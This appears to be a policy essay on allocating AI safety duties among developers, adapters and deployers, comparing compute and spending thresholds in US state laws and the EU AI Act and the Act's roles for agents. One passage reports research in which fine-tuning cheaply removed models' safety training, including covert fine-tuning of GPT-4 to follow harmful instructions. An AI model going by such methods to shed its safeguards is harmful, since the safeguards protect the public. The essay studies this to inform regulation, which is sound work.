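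Suppose the summaries sometimes leave out a patient's allergies. The model's developer can improve the model for every customer and has the most money to spend on testing. But it can't anticipate every clinical use, and may not know that this hospital's doctors write allergies in the margin. The software firm knows more about medicine and can test the product on real notes, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. The hospital sees the mistakes first and can tell its doctors to check each summary, which helps the next patient but doesn't correct the software.

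A law can make each organisation responsible for the part it controls, as South Korea's guidelines try to do for high-impact AI. This is difficult because an adapter's part can range from changing the colour of the screen to retraining most of the model. Colorado's first law treated an adapter as a developer if it made a substantial modification, and Article 25 of the EU Act has a similar rule. The Korean guidelines are more specific for the most powerful models, and list retraining at least a third of the parameters as one example of a change that can transfer the developer's duties. They also treat a firm as a developer if it builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, so the medical software firm would probably count as a developer even if it changed none of the model's weights.

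California, New York and Illinois have separate laws on frontier models that focus on the companies training them. For ordinary applications, a mathematical model suggests that putting the duty on the firm closest to the customer can have bad results, even though that firm knows what the product is for.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to work out how one firm responds when a rule binds another. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the game, a "generalist" firm develops a general-purpose model and a "specialist" firm adapts it for a particular market. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one firm, both or neither. The generalist then invests, the specialist adds to that investment, and the two share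 the revenue from the finished product.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. Let *s* be the safety of the generalist's model and *t* the safety of the finished product. The generalist receives a fraction *d* of the revenue. If each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and costs rise with the square of each firm's own contribution, the profits are:

Generalist: *d* × *t* − *s*²

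Specialist: (1 − *d*) × *t* − (*t* − *s*)²

Suppose they share revenue equally, so *d* is 0.5. Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The generalist can predict this and, by the same calculation, also contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then contribute nothing to safety, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. The specialist's costs rise steeply, but it stays in business because it still makes a tiny profit. The generalist loses a little revenue and saves its entire safety budget. The finished product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule.

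The paper's formulas give these results for an equal split:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss in the second row is small, but a weaker rule would do more damage. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce the product to 0.38, because the generalist would still gain by contributing nothing. Below 0.375, the lost revenue would outweigh the savings, so the rule would not change what the generalist does.

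A "weak" rule here means a minimum no higher than the firms would have reached anyway. A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety in this example (third row), but leaves the specialist with no profit. A slightly stricter rule would force the generalist to contribute more to keep its partner in the market. When rules bind both firms (last row), safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do the same when the time came. The regulation makes both promises enforceable.

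The backfiring effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and his co-authors prove that in the safety-only game, some weak rule for the specialist backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In a version where the firms choose both safety and performance, with costs of the same quadratic form, the effect appears whenever the two goals don't conflict so badly that firms would give up on one of them. Letting the firms renegotiate their shares after they learn of the rule doesn't prevent the effect. A rule for the generalist alone never backfires in the model.

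Some of the assumptions matter a great deal for policy. One is that customers will pay more for a safer product. Otherwise, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, and there would be no investment to lose. This is plausible for a medical summary that must not omit allergies, but much less so for preventing a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, since the buyer of a note-taking program gains little from that. Another assumption is that the generalist knows about the rule and changes its investment in response. A developer with thousands of customers in different industries would probably not invest less in safety because Colorado regulated one of them. It may also sell a chatbot directly to the public, which gives it a reputation to protect.

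The model also reduces safety to a single number that the regulator can measure, and assumes penalties strict enough that no firm sells a product below the minimum. Laufer stresses in the Fast Company Middle East article that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It identifies an incentive, but nobody has yet shown how strong that incentive is among real AI companies. Even so, it gives legislators a reason to be careful about writing current industry practice into law and applying it only to the firms that build applications, which can seem like a safe compromise.

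### What a downstream firm can undo

In the game, the specialist can add safety but never remove it. Laufer and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that real adaptation can make a model less safe, especially when its weights are public. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) starts from this possibility. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another party's foundation model, including by building a scaffold around it. This excludes a hospital that uses a finished product unchanged.

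Williams and colleagues' first reason for regulating such firms is that a modification can cheaply undo an upstream developer's precautions. A company might train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and a second company could then train it to answer them. They cite research in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training at low cost while preserving most of its abilities. In another experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface until it acted on harmful instructions. Training on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safeguards by accident. The medical software firm could do this while teaching a model to read doctors' abbreviations.

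Modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues report a survey of techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a law covers only the company that trained the original model, a much more capable version could reach the market with no one responsible for testing it.

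The case against direct regulation is mostly practical. In 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others, from makers ranging from hobbyists to multinationals. A regulator could hardly inspect them all. Many developers also couldn't comply with demanding duties, since a firm that rents a model through an interface can't examine its weights or training data. Williams and colleagues concede that there are surprisingly few verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm, though this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

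They therefore recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers. Rules for upstream developers should include some duty to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting what customers can change. Governments should then place direct duties on downstream developers only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties should apply to a small group and could include testing a modified model for dangerous new capabilities.

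Like the PNAS paper, Williams and colleagues reject leaving safety entirely to downstream firms. The two papers differ on whether rules for the original developer could ever be enough by themselves. In the PNAS model, a rule for the developer alone guarantees a minimum level of safety that downstream firms can't reduce, whereas Williams and colleagues describe downstream firms that can bring safety close to zero. Whether such a rule is enough probably depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers can use the model only through an interface, the developer can monitor and restrict their changes, so a duty on the developer can accomplish a lot. Once the weights are public, only a duty on whoever modifies the model can cover later changes.

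South Korea's rules for high-impact AI partly address the free-riding problem. The developer and the operator both have duties, but if the developer has already taken the required measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, an operator that has not materially changed the system can adopt those measures as its own. The operator must still adapt them to its circumstances and remains responsible for human oversight and documentation. This gives operators a reason to choose models whose developers have taken the measures, so a developer that cut its safety budget could lose customers.

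## Should the model or the company trigger frontier AI law?

Laws on frontier AI are meant for a handful of developers, and the trigger determines which ones they cover. California, New York and Illinois apply a test based first on the computing that went into a model and then on the developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act mainly uses computing, with a threshold one-tenth as high. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the company's research spending instead. The choice became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the American threshold.

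### Two steps in three states

All three states have enacted their laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Amendments brought the definitions in New York's RAISE Act close to California's, and the act is due to apply from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 delays its heaviest duties until January 2028.

The three laws share a two-step definition, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets out in full. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The developer is also "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million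 in the previous calendar year.

Computing therefore decides whether a developer has any duties, and revenue decides how many. In Illinois the main ones are:

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
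| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of the risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Yes |

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

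The revenue test counts all of a company's sales, whether or not they involve AI. An oil company that trained a frontier model would therefore immediately be a large frontier developer, while a laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not, even if its model were better.

Supporters of California's SB 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections, and also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a committee analysis (California Assembly, 2025). The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then.

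### The EU's lower and softer threshold

A provider whose model passes the EU Act's threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can consider, for example, benchmark results or how many businesses in the EU use the model. The definitions shared by the three state laws give officials no such discretion. A developer can therefore be sure that a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside the state definitions, but not that one at 9.9 × 10^24 is outside the EU's.

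The EU Act has no revenue test for these duties. A start-up whose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute must assess and reduce systemic risks just as Google must, although the code of practice allows smaller firms simpler ways to comply.

### The case for counting money

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had linked this figure to catastrophic risk. Supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. But in the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models in mathematics and coding by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing for each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in those subjects,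 though it was almost certainly below the threshold.

Training compute is also hard to count. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether the compute used to produce that material counts. Training runs regularly fail and restart from a saved copy, which raises the question of whether to count the repeated work. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a powerful successor with less compute than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislatures could answer all these questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to choose whichever counting method keeps a model just below the threshold.

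The Illinois definition counts the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention failed runs or the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material written by other models. The EU Act's explanatory text does count synthetic data generation before release, so the same model could have a higher official total under EU law than under Illinois law.

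Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion clause counts planned as well as past spending, so it could cover a well-funded new laboratory before the laboratory finished a model. But the clause still has to define the technology, which it does as advanced models trained on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's. An accountant would have to separate the chips a company uses for this research from those it uses to answer customers' questions, and the company may use the same chips for both on the same day.

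The paper separates this trigger from what the law then requires. Once a company spends enough to be covered, its duties could be as light as publishing some facts about its riskiest activities, or as heavy as the licensing and constant inspection of nuclear power plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, but they want them to apply to the whole company because some dangers don't come from any single model. A thief might steal an algorithm that lets a hostile government train powerful models. Two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, for instance if one can act autonomously but is weak in biology, and the other can explain how to make a pathogen but can't act autonomously.

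The Illinois law partly does this. It requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased model weights, including against the developer's own staff. But the law's list of required topics does not mention secret algorithms, and the framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", so it might not cover the biology model in the example if that model were small.

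Company-wide duties would also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model. Illinois requires a transparency report with each new frontier model or "substantially modified version", but developers adjust their models constantly. The law leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies disclose at regular intervals whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and disclose major decisions in between. How a company labelled its models would then not affect what it had to report.

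They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so American law regulates many financial institutions as companies. A widely used AI model seems closer to the bank's product, since its safety depends on the developer's monitoring and on defences against new attacks. This is a good argument for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a spending trigger, because a law with a model-based trigger could impose the same duties.

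### The case for keeping compute

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, favoured compute thresholds combined with other measures over thresholds based on the developer. They wrote in April 2025, three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but the views are their own.

Arnold and Bernardo would judge a threshold partly by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it copes with change. They think computing power does well on the first three. More computing power generally produced more capable models, and the most capable were the most likely to have unexpected abilities. A developer can't easily pretend to have used a tenth of the computing power it actually used, and will usually know well in advance whether its next model is near the threshold.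 They add that the special problems of foundation models come from the models rather than from their creators, who vary considerably.

A compute threshold copes less well with change, and Arnold and Bernardo concede that better algorithms and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) could make any threshold obsolete. They suggest using compute as a first filter and tests of a model's capabilities as a second. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous ability triggers the law, developers will have a reason not to look for it. Putting compute first largely addresses this problem if developers who exceed the threshold must test their models. Developers below the threshold would still have a reason not to look.

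A company might avoid a spending threshold by splitting into subsidiaries, and it might avoid the state laws the same way, because they count revenue. Illinois adds up the revenues of companies under common control. It also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so if one subsidiary did the first 9 × 10^25 operations of training and its sister company did the next 3 × 10^25, a court could treat them as one frontier developer. A spending law could include both provisions.

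A spending rule has more difficulty covering small firms with capable models. A high threshold deliberately leaves them out to protect start-ups, which is reasonable only while dangerous models are expensive.

### Three invented models

The differences are easier to see with figures. Suppose that three companies each release a general-purpose model in both Illinois and the EU.

The first company has $20 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The second is a start-up that has $30 million in revenue and spends $400 million on research. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations. The third has $50 million in revenue and spends $40 million on research. It trained a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, using answers from another company's much larger model, which had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

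| Model | Illinois definition | EU Act | $1 billion spending clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company, 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Presumed to have systemic risk | Company covered |
| Start-up, 2 × 10^26 | Covered, with the lighter duties | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| Distilled model, 5 × 10^24 | Probably not covered | Not presumed, but the Commission could designate it | Not covered |

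The rich company has no duties in Illinois because revenue matters only once a developer has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Further training after release could change that. If the company adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 9.5 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. Another 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and make the company a large frontier developer, even though its customers may hardly notice the update.

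The company could avoid this by branching the original model into three versions, for coding, science and office work, and training each with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. It would have used 1.25 × 10^26 operations in total, but only 9.5 × 10^25 would have gone into any one version, including the original model's training. The definition refers to the computing behind "a foundation model", so on the natural reading none of the three is a frontier model. A product that sends each question to the right version might still be as useful, and as dangerous, as a single model above the threshold.

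The start-up's model took two and a half times as much computing as the rich company's, and Illinois covers it. But the start-up only has to publish basic facts, report incidents and avoid false statements. It must list the languages its model supports, but need not publish an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the start-up's revenue later passes $500 million, the full duties start in the next calendar year, with 90 days' grace before it must hire an auditor. If a technology giant buys control of the start-up, the giant's revenue counts too, but the revenue of a large investor without control does not.

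The spending clause leaves out the start-up. A lower threshold of, say, $300 million would include it, but would also include a company that spent the same amount on dozens of modest models.

The distilled model's legal position depends largely on what counts as a "preceding foundation model" in the Illinois definition. Distillation normally trains a new, smaller model on the large model's answers, in a separate training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, and leaves the large model unchanged. But developers can also make a small model by deleting parts of a large one and retraining what is left. In that case the large model is arguably the "preceding" one, and its 3 × 10^26 operations count. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal positions because of how their developers made them.

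The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Whether it covered the $40 million company would have depended on how much of its budget the company spent on this one model.

A company that makes both the large model and the small one remains a frontier developer, but the small model is still probably not a frontier model. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents involving such models.

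A fourth case also tests the counting rule. Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on a home computer. A court would probably not treat the hobbyist as a frontier developer, even though the modified model took more than 10^26 operations in total. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the hobbyist has used almost no computing power. The drafters could have made this exclusion plainer.

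### Anthropic's models below the threshold

The rich company in the example is less hypothetical than it was when the states wrote their laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage from the statement quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported that most took less than 10^26.

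The same post links to a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This makes it comparable with the Illinois definition, which also counts those stages. It is less clear whether the figure includes failed runs or the generation of training material, and this could determine whether a model near the threshold meets the definition.

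The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from the state laws, because a developer needs only one model above 10^26 to be covered, and "most" allows for several. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, so a single frontier model would make it a large frontier developer.

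In Illinois, the framework, risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reports that the law requires all concern frontier models. Suppose Anthropic trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and four with 6 × 10^25. The law would cover the company, but Anthropic could release the four smaller models without a transparency report or a summary of their risks, even if one of them were the best in the world at finding flaws in software. It might publish the same information anyway, as most leading developers do, but this part of the law would not require it to.

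A competitor that trained only models like those four would not be covered at all. This gap is more serious because the competitor would not have to publish a safety framework or report an incident, whatever its revenue.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations still covers much of this range. The provider of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would have to assess systemic risks in Europe, even though no frontier law covers that model in Illinois. If "considerably less" ever comes to mean below 10^25, the EU's presumption would miss such models too, and the Commission would have to designate them individually.

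Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would easily cover Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Some of that pays for serving customers, but research spending would fall below $1 billion only if it were less than 2.5 percent of the total. The spending rule is therefore better at identifying a leading developer even after its models have become cheaper to train.

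It does less well on the claim that a spending threshold would rarely need changing. The same estimate puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in 2023 at $433 million, so the annual rate has risen roughly ninetyfold in about three years. A threshold that would have covered only a few leading companies in 2025 could soon cover many that are well behind them. A fixed compute threshold seems to have the opposite problem, missing a growing number of capable models as methods improve. Regulators can at least use company accounts to anticipate when a spending threshold will cover too many companies, but training compute is mostly secret, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

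Kaplan's article is mainly about another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better methods, because a more efficient design reaches a lower loss with the same amount of computing.

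Loss would be a weak legal trigger because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that Kaplan says teaches models to write code and solve science problems. The rich company's coding and science versions would therefore have the same loss as the original model. Regulators would also have to agree on which text every developer's model must predict, since a model predicts some kinds of text better than others. Both laboratories presented loss as a way to pace their own work, and neither proposal is binding.

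### Who can change the figure

Arnold and Bernardo call updating the threshold perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because without updates it will stop covering the right models. They would let a competent agency update it at predictable intervals, within limits set by the legislature in the law. For example, the agency might be allowed to add only models that are the most advanced in at least one field. This would address the fear that an agency might use a law on catastrophic risk to regulate ordinary chatbots.

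California chose a slower way to update its definitions. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but the final amendments removed this power, according to the California Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must report by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature must then pass a new law to change any of the definitions.

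The California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments for that report on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still use the disclosure, and could make either of two fairly simple recommendations. One is to lower the threshold towards the EU's, which would bring back models like the four in the example but would also cover many older and weaker ones. The other is to keep 10^26 for deciding which companies are covered, and extend large developers' duties to their most capable models regardless of how much computing those models used. That would be closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid, but the state would still need a lower threshold or a spending test to cover a competitor that had never passed 10^26.

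Another proposal in California would go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended that the government set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, this would include a two-person firm that makes a spam filter, so a legislature that adopted the idea would probably have to bring back some threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

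A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines almost every kind of trigger. Its criteria include a valuation above $10 billion for companies in which AI is a substantial part, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than 500 AI staff, and training above 10^26 operations. It has a separate requirement about frontier capabilities. The valuation and fundraising criteria would cover a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which the revenue test misses. But a company's valuation can halve in a bad month on the stock market, and its safety duties should not end for that reason.

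### Banning traits or naming companies

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, avoids numerical thresholds. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in Reason magazine in November, argued that the bill would cover systems that already exist. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

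A ban based on traits could apply to the distilled model, which most of the other rules miss, because it would apply regardless of how much computing or money went into the model. However, a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will pass 10^26 operations, but may discover only during or after training that it has a forbidden ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about incentives applies especially here, since a developer that looked for the trait and found it would have evidence of its own offence. A workable ban would probably need compulsory testing and another trigger to decide who must test.

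The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on named companies instead. Reuters's December article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's title can mislead because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, is aimed at systems far more capable than most.

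A list of names makes clear who is included, and none of the six companies could drop out by training a more efficient model. A list can also include a company better known for making chips than for training models, as this one does with Nvidia. But the commitments are voluntary, so the accord would not apply to the start-up with the 2 × 10^26 model unless it chose to sign, even if it overtook all six companies next year.

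## Which agents and users fall between the AI Act's roles?

The EU's AI Act has no special rules for AI agents, and the European Commission thinks it does not need any. An agent is normally an AI system, so the company that sells it is a provider and the organisation that uses it is a deployer. These roles work well if the agent does the job its provider advertised. They are harder to apply if a user or the agent itself chooses the job later, if the agent's behaviour changes over time, if ordinary software does part of the work, or if the user is a private individual. The Act still gives somebody duties in most of these cases, but it may be unclear who has them, and they may be very light.

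### Agents as systems

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes the whole product an AI system. The Act's rules for models therefore apply to the model, and its rules for systems apply to the agent. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The answer describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

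*AI Agents Under EU Law*, which Luca Nannini and eight co-authors published in April 2026, agrees that the definition covers agents. The definition's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" fits both an agent that asks permission before every step and one that never asks. Sending an email or paying an invoice counts as influencing an environment. The paper sorts agents into nine kinds by the work they do, from customer service to health care. Most are built as a language model that calls tools, but their legal treatment differs greatly. An agent that summarises meetings is subject only to the disclosure rules, while one that screens CVs is high-risk.

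*Mind the Gap*, by Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, is much more critical of the definitions. They surveyed the main treaties and legislation and found that none contains a binding definition of agentic AI that has gained wide acceptance. They argue that official descriptions repeatedly make four mistakes: they treat software as if it thought, confuse a powerful model with an agent, treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and misunderstand how agents learn and remember. They drew their own definition from the documentation of six developers. In short, an agentic system pursues goals through several steps, using tools, other systems and other agents, with minimal human intervention once someone has set the objectives.

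On their account, an agent's power to act comes from the loop in which software calls a model, acts on the output and calls the model again. A small, old model that can write to a company's database may therefore be more of an agent than the world's best model would be if it could only produce text. This seems right, and careless definitions can have odd results. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses "agentic AI" only for software that coordinates several sub-agents. Under that definition, an office assistant would become agentic halfway through a task, when it created its first sub-agent.

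But a better definition of an agent would only describe more accurately what the Act regulates. If the EU adopted Osmond and Jego's wording, a court would still not know whether the seller or the customer was responsible for what the agent did.

### Four firms and one instruction

Suppose Firm M supplies a general-purpose model. Firm A builds an office agent on the model and sells it, under its own name, for handling email, calendars and documents. A recruiter at Firm D tells the agent to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job. The agent creates a sub-agent to do the first sort, and the sub-agent sends each CV to a tool run by Firm S, which counts words from a fixed list and returns a score.

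As the model's provider, Firm M must document the model and give Firm A the information needed to build on it, whatever Firm D later does with the agent. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit, argues that model providers have a particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise. That is a reason to expect more of Firm M, but Firm A is still the agent's provider because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name.

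Firm D is the deployer, even though it has no control over the agent's code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, and does not require technical control. They also confirm that employees who act under their employer's instructions and control are not separate deployers.

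High-risk duties apply only if the agent is a high-risk system, which depends largely on how Firm A describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For any system, a disclaimer does not help if the provider's marketing promotes the excluded use.

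The table follows the draft guidelines and assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Step | Firm A leaves room for recruitment | Firm A consistently excludes recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm M supplies the model | Firm M is the model's provider | Firm M is the model's provider |
| Firm A sells the agent | Firm A is the provider of a high-risk system | Firm A is the provider of an ordinary system |
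| Firm D's recruiter asks for a ranking | Firm D is the deployer | Firm D is the deployer, and probably also becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| The agent creates a sub-agent | The sub-agent is part of Firm A's system | The sub-agent is part of the system that Firm D now provides |
| The sub-agent calls the tool | Firm S is a supplier to Firm A | Firm S is a supplier to Firm D |

In the right-hand column, Firm D becomes a provider under Article 25 because it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. In the left-hand column, the agent was already high-risk, so this rule doesn't apply, and Firm D remains a deployer unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the agent. A customer therefore has much heavier duties, and less right to its supplier's help, if the supplier clearly ruled out using the agent for recruitment.

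The classification stays the same when the recruiter reads the ranking and makes the final choice. According to the chapter on listed uses in the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for. In South Korea, by contrast, a proper human review can take the same tool out of the high-impact category. Under the AI Act, a provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which a ranking of applicants by their personal data will usually do. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, therefore warns employers that a tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

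The sub-agent's position is fairly clear, because Firm A's software created it and nobody sold it separately. The draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one system for classification if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and they expressly extend this to agents that work together. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the rule to discourage providers from splitting up a product to keep parts of it out of the high-risk class. However, if the sub-agent were another company's product that Firm A's agent had found online and used, the draft would make the whole arrangement high-risk without specifying which company was its provider.

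Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, Firm D's ranking is mainly a matter for data protection and discrimination law.

### Purposes set at run time

The right-hand column of the table assumes an answer to a question that Article 25 leaves open, which is whether one typed instruction can change a system's intended purpose. CERRE discusses several cases close to this one. In the clearest, a company connects a general-purpose system to a recruiting tool, which feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs through a prepared prompt and returns a shortlist. That company becomes a provider although it has changed nothing inside the system. It is less clear what happens when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills. If the threshold were low, CERRE warns, many ordinary deployers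 would become providers. (CERRE's members, among them Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the study appeared, though its author alone is responsible for the contents.)

Firm D's recruiter falls between the two. The recruiter asked for the kind of output that makes recruitment software high-risk, but did not build a tool. If the recruiter saves the instruction and uses it for every vacancy, Firm D looks much more like the company with the recruiting tool. The Commission will need to specify in its forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 whether repeated use matters.

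A harder problem is that agents can take up a high-risk task that nobody gave them. Suppose a manager at Firm D asks the agent to clear a crowded inbox. The inbox contains 60 job applications, and the agent sorts them by quality, forwards the best ten and sends refusals to the rest. The manager never chose to use AI in recruitment, and Firm A may have told customers not to. CERRE concludes that the rule on changed purposes is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from someone's decision to use it for that purpose.

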